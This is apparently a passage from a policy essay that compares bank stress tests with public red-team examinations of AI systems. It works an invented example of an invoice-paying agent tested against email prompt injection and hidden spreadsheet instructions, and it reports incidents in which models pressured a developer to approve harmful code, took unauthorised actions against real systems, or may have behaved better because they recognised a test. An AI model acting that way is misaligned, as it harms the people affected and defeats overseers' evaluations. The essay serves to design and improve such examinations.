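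When results follow a trend, averaging mainly delays changes in requirements. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) points out that the fall in the banks' combined capital ratio shrank from 2.8 points in the 2024 test to 1.6 in 2026. While the falls keep shrinking, averaging makes requirements slightly tougher. Risk.net's *DFAST averaging reform would hit 75% of tested banks* found that 16 of the 22 banks tested in both 2025 and 2026 would have had a larger fall with averaging. But if risks start to grow, requirements will lag behind them.

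Under the calendar the Fed proposed, risky loans could take more than three years to have their full effect on a bank's buffer. Suppose a bank makes a batch of them in October 2028, just after that year's snapshot. The loans first count in the test of June 2030. Half of their effect reaches the buffer in January 2031, and the rest in January 2032. The Fed can recalculate a buffer sooner if a bank's risks change materially, but it would have to notice the change and be willing to act on it.

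Averaging successive test results works poorly for AI systems because they change much faster than loan books. Suppose the old version of an agent had an attack success rate of 2% and the new one has a rate of 10%. The average is 6%, which describes neither version. If the limit were 7%, the developer could release the new version even though its own rate exceeds the limit. An examiner who wants a steadier figure should average several tests of the same version.

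### Separating the test from capital

Barr would remove the incentive to game the test by setting buffers through general rules instead of test results. The Fed would still publish each bank's result. He thinks a buffer of 2.5% is about right for most banks other than those most important to the world financial system. For the big trading banks, he suggests an extra requirement linked to their trading risks. In exceptional cases, the Fed could order an individual bank to hold more capital.

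One legal advantage of no longer using the test to set a binding requirement, Barr says, is that the Fed could stop publishing its models and scenarios for comment and change them whenever it noticed a new danger. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, also wants the Fed to stop setting capital with the test and use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, according to Bao.

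The Bank Policy Institute told Banking Dive that Barr's plan was poor policy and conflicted with the law and with the Fed's commitments to a federal court. Its opposition is unsurprising because it was suing for more disclosure, which the plan would end.

Barr concedes that general rules fit each bank less well, which is a more serious drawback. The problem appears larger than he implies. In the June 2026 figures, 16 of the 25 banks on the Fed's list that have no surcharge for global importance have buffers above 2.5%, though several are only just above it. Capital One and Citizens are both at 4.5%. The Fed tests neither bank's trading book, so a charge on trading would probably not replace the two percentage points they would lose.

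The Fed could make up the difference with individual orders, but these would rest partly on supervisors' judgement, which banks objected to when the Fed could veto their dividends. Appeals also tend to be for lower requirements, since no bank is likely to ask for a higher one. In 2025 Morgan Stanley asked for a lower buffer and got one. Barr supported the decision, but American Banker's *Fed lowers Morgan Stanley's stress capital requirement* quotes him as hoping that the Fed would also act when requirements were too low.

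Cook's less drastic suggestion is to keep the scored test and add exploratory scenarios that don't determine capital. An AI regulator could combine the two ideas by setting basic limits for every system, such as human approval for large payments, and letting the examiner explore freely without penalizing every finding. But a developer gains little from making an agent robust if it faces the same limits as a fragile one, so some consequence has to depend on the result.

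### Choosing a consequence for an AI system

| Consequence | Effect on the danger | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication alone | Depends on how customers and the developer react | Attackers read the results too | Minor harms that customers can judge |
| Duty to fix and retest | Removes the flaw, if the repair works | A repair may not exist | Most serious flaws |
| Limits on deployment | Reduces the harm immediately | Somebody has to enforce the limits | Agents that can act or spend money |
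| Refusal of release | Keeps that version away from users | Examiners may hesitate to use it | Grave or irreversible harm |

When a developer is required to fix a problem, the examiner should set a deadline and state what will happen if the developer misses it. The banks in the 2009 stress tests knew both. If an AI examiner announces in advance that a developer who misses the deadline must go back to the previous version, the examiner won't have to decide on a consequence while the developer is lobbying against it.

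The retest should use new attacks of the same kind. It should also include ordinary requests, so that a developer under a deadline can't pass by making the system refuse anything that mentions medicines.

A fixed pass mark would give small measurement errors large consequences. If the limit is 5% and a system's true rate is also 5%, it will pass about half the time. With 1,000 attempts, the measured rate could easily be 4.3% or 5.7%, and the difference might decide whether a product reaches the market. The developer would then have a strong incentive to dispute individual grades. That incentive would be weaker if the consequence grew gradually as the result worsened, as the bank buffer does above its floor.

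### What could play the part of capital

A bank can add as much capital as its stress test result requires, and that capital can absorb losses whatever their cause. AI developers have no equally general remedy.

Developers could set money aside or buy insurance. This would pay fraud victims and give developers a reason to prevent further fraud, but it would not reduce the harm already done, and no payment makes up for a successful chemical attack.

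Limits on what a system can do come closer, at least for agents. Consider an agent that pays invoices, and suppose the examiner will tolerate expected thefts of $200,000 a year:

largest loss allowed per attack = tolerable annual loss ÷ (attacks per year × attack success rate)

| Attack success rate | Successful attacks, out of 2,000 a year | Largest loss allowed per attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | $10,000 |
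| 5% | 100 | $2,000 |
| 10% | 200 | $1,000 |

Like the stress capital buffer, this formula increases the burden in proportion to how poor the result is. The developer can earn a higher limit by making the agent harder to fool. A measured rate of 4.3% instead of 5.7% would raise the limit from about $1,750 to $2,300, so the developer would have little reason to sue over the difference.

Like bank capital, the limit also gives some protection against unforeseen losses, because it caps the loss from a trick that no examiner thought to try. It must apply to the total an attacker can take in one attack, or a thief will send ten small invoices instead of one large one. The number of attacks is also a guess that the examiner will have to revise. If criminals made 20,000 attempts instead of 2,000, losses could be ten times as high under the same limit.

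No such limit works for dangerous information, because a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent can do all the harm in one answer. For those requests, the examiner has to block the answer or restrict who can ask, for example by giving the most capable version only to laboratories that have proved who they are.

### Flaws that nobody knows how to fix

Developers have made prompt injection harder but have not found a way to eliminate it. If an examiner orders a complete repair, it must either ban every agent that reads web pages or accept a repair it knows is incomplete. It would probably accept the incomplete repair, and developers would soon stop taking its orders seriously.

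The examiner would do better to ask whether the developer can contain the flaw. An agent that reads emails from strangers could work without access to the company's bank account, or prepare payments for a person to approve. The examiner would then attack the whole arrangement, including the approval step, since an employee who sees 300 requests a day may approve them all unread.

Permission to operate with a known flaw should expire after a few months unless the examiner renews it. Otherwise a temporary exception can last for years, as OFHEO's old model did. The published result should describe the flaw and the limits on the permission, so that customers don't remove a safeguard without knowing its purpose.

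The same limits should apply to every product with the flaw. If an examiner restricts only the developer it tested first, customers may move to a competitor with the same flaw, and the danger will be just as great. If the flaw could help someone cause mass deaths and nobody can contain it, the examiner should refuse release, even if the developer has done everything anyone could reasonably ask.

### Weights that are already public

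Once a developer has published a model's weights, an examiner has no good remedy. It can ask the main download sites and cloud companies to stop offering the model, and a fine may deter other developers, but neither affects copies that people have already downloaded.

The examiner can often do more for the likely targets. If a public model is good at writing a particular kind of malware, the examiner can privately warn the companies whose software is vulnerable and give them time to fix it before it publishes anything. For biological threats, the examiner can tell firms that make DNA to order which purchases to check.

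The Fed's former power to veto bank dividends is a useful precedent for deciding how a developer may release its next model. A bank can't easily get money back from its shareholders, so the Fed reviewed the bank's plan before it paid them. Publishing a model's weights is at least as hard to reverse. An examiner could let a developer sell access to a hosted model while it repairs moderate flaws, but require a satisfactory retest before the developer publishes the weights. A few months of hosted use would also show which attacks criminals try, while the developer can still withdraw the model.

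## A worked examination, from sampling to the published report

No government has yet taken a mandatory public red-team examination through a full cycle and named the developer, so the developer, system and scores in this example are invented. The arithmetic would work the same way for a real system. The invented system is an AI agent called Clerk, which reads a small company's email and pays its suppliers up to $2,000 at a time without asking anyone.

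### Choosing the threats

The examiner chooses three threats, naming the attacker, the access and the harm in each:

- A stranger who knows only the company's email address gets Clerk to send a payment.
- The same stranger gets Clerk to reveal a supplier's bank details.
- An employee with no scientific training, using Clerk's chat window, obtains workable instructions for making a nerve agent.

Clerk is an accounts assistant, but the examination includes a question about a nerve agent because Clerk runs on a general-purpose model that might be able to answer it.

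*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should publish and defend the assumptions behind such tests. Three of them apply here: that the threats cover what real attackers would try, that failing the test tasks means failing at the real crime, and that the testers brought out the system's worst behavior. For Clerk, one assumption that a reader who knows about fraud might dispute is that thieves will write to it directly and won't talk an employee into forwarding their message.

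Barnett and Thiergart would have regulators halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. They also think many of the assumptions can't be justified well at present, so this rule would halt a great deal of development. An examiner who finds it too strict can still publish the list of assumptions, so that readers know when a good score no longer applies.

### Drawing the public and hidden sets

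For the two email threats, the examiner invents 300 tricks, such as a fake notice that a supplier has changed banks, and words each one in four ways. It then divides the tricks at random into a public set, a hidden set for the first test, and another hidden set for the retest. Each set has 100 tricks, which makes 400 attacks. The examiner publishes the public set in March and tests Clerk in July. Only the hidden attacks count towards the score, because the developer could have tuned Clerk to the public ones.

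The examiner puts all four wordings of a trick in the same set, either public or hidden. If one wording were public and another hidden, a developer who trained Clerk on the public one would probably improve its score on both, and comparing the two sets would not reveal the training.

Where the tricks come from can also make the test unfair. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of questions that are easy for people. A starting question was accepted only if at least one of five chosen models got it wrong in four tries. This removes questions that every model can answer, but it may put those five models at a slight disadvantage against models outside the group. If Clerk's examiner collected tricks that had worked on last year's Clerk, the test would be unfair in the same way. The examiner therefore writes the tricks before trying them on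 any system, and accepts that some will be useless.

There are precedents both for publishing some of the prompts and for keeping the rest private. Kelly and colleagues published about a fifth of their prompts, sampled to represent the different categories. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions, keeps some questions private to detect models that have overfitted to the public ones.

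### Running and scoring the test

The examiner appoints a second team with its own attacks and automated judge, so that the two teams are less likely to share blind spots. Neither team may have a stake in the result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar condition for the company's outside evaluators, who shouldn't hold its shares.

In July the developer registers the version it is selling. The lead examiner opens an ordinary customer account with the standard settings, then connects Clerk to a mailbox and a dummy bank that the examiner controls. The payment attacks are easy to score because the examiner can check whether the money arrived. A program can also search Clerk's emails for the bank details Clerk was supposed to protect.

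The nerve-agent replies need a judge, and a judge's mistakes matter more when breaches are rare. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of how robots behave around people, a language model agreed with the majority of three human graders on about 90% of the items checked. Suppose Clerk's judge is right 90% of the time on breaches and safe replies alike, and the true attack success rate is 3%. The judge would report a rate of:

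0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.1 = 12.4%

More than three-quarters of those "breaches" would be false alarms, so experts read every reply the judge flags and a sample of those it passes.

Experts disagree as well, and *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) collects evidence of this from exam marking. In a British clinical exam for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. In a study of computing education, 28 graders who shared a rubric hardly agreed at all. Clerk's examiner has two experts read each flagged reply separately and publishes how often they disagreed.

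### What a clean score can show

In the first 300 attempts to get help with a nerve agent, Clerk gives no help that would work. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would make 300 failures even less likely, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound. The examiner runs more automated attempts, and after 3,000 without a success the bound is 0.1%.

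If the true success rate were 0.1% per attempt, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

To keep this attacker's chance of success below 5%, the rate would have to be about 0.005%. The examiner would need roughly 58,000 attempts without a success to establish that.

Even the 0.1% bound is a little optimistic, because it rises to 0.125% if the judge and the experts together miss a fifth of real breaches. Repetition is a bigger problem. Suppose the 3,000 attempts were 300 ideas tried ten times each, and an idea that fails once always fails. The repeats then add no information, and the bound on the chance that the next new idea succeeds is still 1%. None of these figures covers an attacker who is much better than the examiner's team.

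### Checking whether the developer tuned to the public set

On the email threats, 8 of the 400 public attacks succeed, or 2%, and 36 of the 400 hidden ones, or 9%. The gap is 7 percentage points, and its standard error is:

√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 400 + 0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 400) = 1.6 points

The 95% interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from roughly 4 to 10 points, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap.

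This calculation treats all 400 attacks in a set as independent. If the four wordings of a trick always succeeded or failed together, each set would contain only 100 independent results, and the interval would widen to about 1 to 13 points. The right width is probably between the two.

The gap indicates tuning only if the two sets were equally hard to resist. Clerk's sets were drawn by lot, so they differ in difficulty only by chance, which the interval allows for. But many examiners will have an old public set and write a new hidden one, and the newer attacks may be better. They can check by running both sets on a comparable agent that its developer finished before the public set came out. Suppose 9% of public attacks and 10% of hidden ones succeed against that older agent. The hidden set then looks about 1 point harder, which leaves a gap of 6 points for Clerk, with an interval of roughly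 1 to 11. If the older agent's rates had been 3% and 10%, the difference in difficulty would account for Clerk's entire gap.

A clear gap doesn't prove bad faith, because the developer may have used the public attacks as a checklist, which is partly what they are for, and blocked them without fixing the underlying weakness. The examiner publishes the gap without accusing anyone of cheating and uses 9% as the score.

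### One attempt and many

That 9% comes from trying each attack once, but a thief can send the same email repeatedly. The examiner therefore tries each hidden attack four times, which makes 16 attempts per trick across the four wordings. Of the 100 tricks, 35 work at least once. If every attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, about 78 would. Clerk apparently resists most tricks reliably and falls for some often, so the developer can start with the ones that often work.

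Kelly and colleagues found a similar contrast with ordinary questions. The five best of the 18 models they tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The average for those five fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, on repeated tries and on closely related versions of a question. Some smaller models were far less consistent, although they could usually find the right answer at least once.

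Consistency matters most in a safeguard, so the examiner publishes both the share of single attempts that succeeded (9%) and the share of tricks that worked at least once in 16 attempts (35%).

The second team tries 150 attacks of its own, and 18 of them (12%) succeed. That is close enough to 9% that chance could explain the difference. The team also finds that Clerk follows instructions placed in the hidden columns of a spreadsheet, a method that none of the 300 tricks had used. The examiner adds this flaw to the list of repairs.

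### The repair and the retest

On 1 August the developer receives the results and has 45 days to repair Clerk. It changes Clerk to ignore hidden columns and to require a person to confirm any new bank details. The examiner then tests the repaired Clerk and a stored copy of the old one with the hidden set it kept for the retest.

| Email attacks | Successes in 400 attempts | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
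| Public set, old Clerk | 8 | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| First hidden set, old Clerk | 36 | 9% | 7% to 12% |
| Second hidden set, old Clerk | 34 | 8.5% | 6% to 12% |
| Second hidden set, repaired Clerk | 10 | 2.5% | 1% to 5% |

The old Clerk did about equally badly on both hidden sets, so an easier second set can't explain the improvement. The repair cut the rate by 6 percentage points (interval roughly 3 to 9). The second team separately confirms that the spreadsheet trick no longer works. The examiner also repeats the 3,000 nerve-agent attempts, because a bound for the old version doesn't apply to the new one.

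The repair may have made Clerk less useful. Clerk wrongly held up 15 of 500 genuine invoices before the repair and 25 of 500 afterwards. The rise is 2 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from just below zero to a little over 4, so the examiner can't tell whether Clerk has become worse. The examiner publishes the figures anyway, since customers will soon find out.

Clerk may also have behaved better because it recognised the retest. Real evaluators have faced this problem. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an Anthropic model pressured a real software developer to approve harmful code. Anthropic and the institute agreed that this model was the most aggressive of those they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved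 training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

Clerk's examiner can't settle the question either, but it can look for signs. Clerk's written reasoning mentions a possible test in 80 of the 400 retest runs. All ten successful attacks are among the other 320, a rate of 3.1%. That is still far below 8.5%, which is some reassurance but not proof.

### What to publish, and when

Security researchers face the same choice when they find a flaw in ordinary software. They usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the company privately, set a deadline, and publish when it passes, even if the company has done nothing. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has normally allowed 45 days. Google's Project Zero has allowed 90, plus another 30 if the company fixes the flaw in time, so that users can install the fix. In 2025 Project Zero also began announcing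 the affected product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, without technical details.

Clerk runs on its developer's computers, so a repair reaches every customer at once and 45 days is reasonable. A model that customers run on their own machines would need longer.

| When | What Clerk's examiner publishes |
|---|---|
| Within a week of the first results | The version tested, the general weakness, how customers can protect themselves, and the repair deadline |
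| At the deadline, repaired or not | Results of both tests with counts and intervals, the public-hidden gap, each team's findings, the effect on genuine invoices, the assumptions, and a list of anything withheld |
| A year later | The hidden attacks and their grades, except attacks that still work on some product |
| Never | The nerve-agent prompts, the replies, and the detailed grading notes |

The early notice is the most debatable entry, because thieves could learn from it that emailing Clerk may be worth their time. But thieves already send false invoices to every company they can find, while Clerk's customers don't know that they should require a person to approve payments. The case for early notice is weaker for the nerve-agent threat, because customers can do little to protect themselves and the notice would mainly help attackers. If the nerve-agent attempts had succeeded, the examiner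 would have told the developer and the government first, and published only once the developer had closed the gap or withdrawn the product.

The examiner publishes counts as well as percentages because a rate of 0% is much weaker evidence after 30 attempts than after 3,000. It also keeps the first result published after the repair. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, did something similar in its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published both an original and an updated review, and recommended the original, which covered the report as METR first received it (METR, 2026).

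Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing evidence along with verdicts. Readers can then judge for themselves instead of relying on the evaluator, and a company gains less by choosing a friendly evaluator. She also accepts that transparency has limits. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, it described its methods but didn't release its prompts or code.

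### What readers can check when evidence is missing

Anthropic withholds some safety information because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company gives outside evaluators extensive access and has them publish their conclusions with whatever evidence they can share. METR's reviews show how much a reader can learn from this arrangement.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed whether Anthropic's models were likely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. Anthropic had rated the risk as low. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from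 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The public can check part of this. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument as numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, so readers can see which claims the reviewers doubt. Readers also know that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and redacted nothing.

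Readers of the public version can't check the evidence about monitoring. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of that version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version would have overrated the monitoring. The reviewers were also limited, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

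METR later had much more access but could publish less of what it saw. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up their work. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows which conclusions readers have to take on trust, though it doesn't let anyone repeat the analysis.

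Withholding figures is most misleading when a result is close to a limit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately about how much AI was speeding up its research. The public report put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private one gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but hid how close that estimate was to two.

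Clerk's examiner therefore publishes "2.5%, with an interval of 1% to 5%" even if the rule requires only a statement that the rate is under 5%. When the examiner withholds evidence, it says what kind and whether that evidence made its opinion of Clerk better or worse. If nothing important is missing, one sentence saying so is enough. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for example, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

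Someone other than the developer also has to read the uncut version. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and reviewed Anthropic's cuts to the public version. The second team does this for Clerk, except for the nerve-agent material, which goes to experts with security clearance.

### Signs that an examination has gone wrong

- The test affects people outside it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.
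- A later search of the logs finds something serious that the first search missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of about 141,000 transcripts turned up three cases of models breaking into real systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth.
- Outside experts reject many of the grades. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* could be wrong.
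- The system resists every attack but also fails to do the ordinary work mixed in with them.
- The examiner keeps adding attempts until the rate falls below the limit, then stops. It should fix the number in advance.
- The publication date moves after the developer has seen the result.
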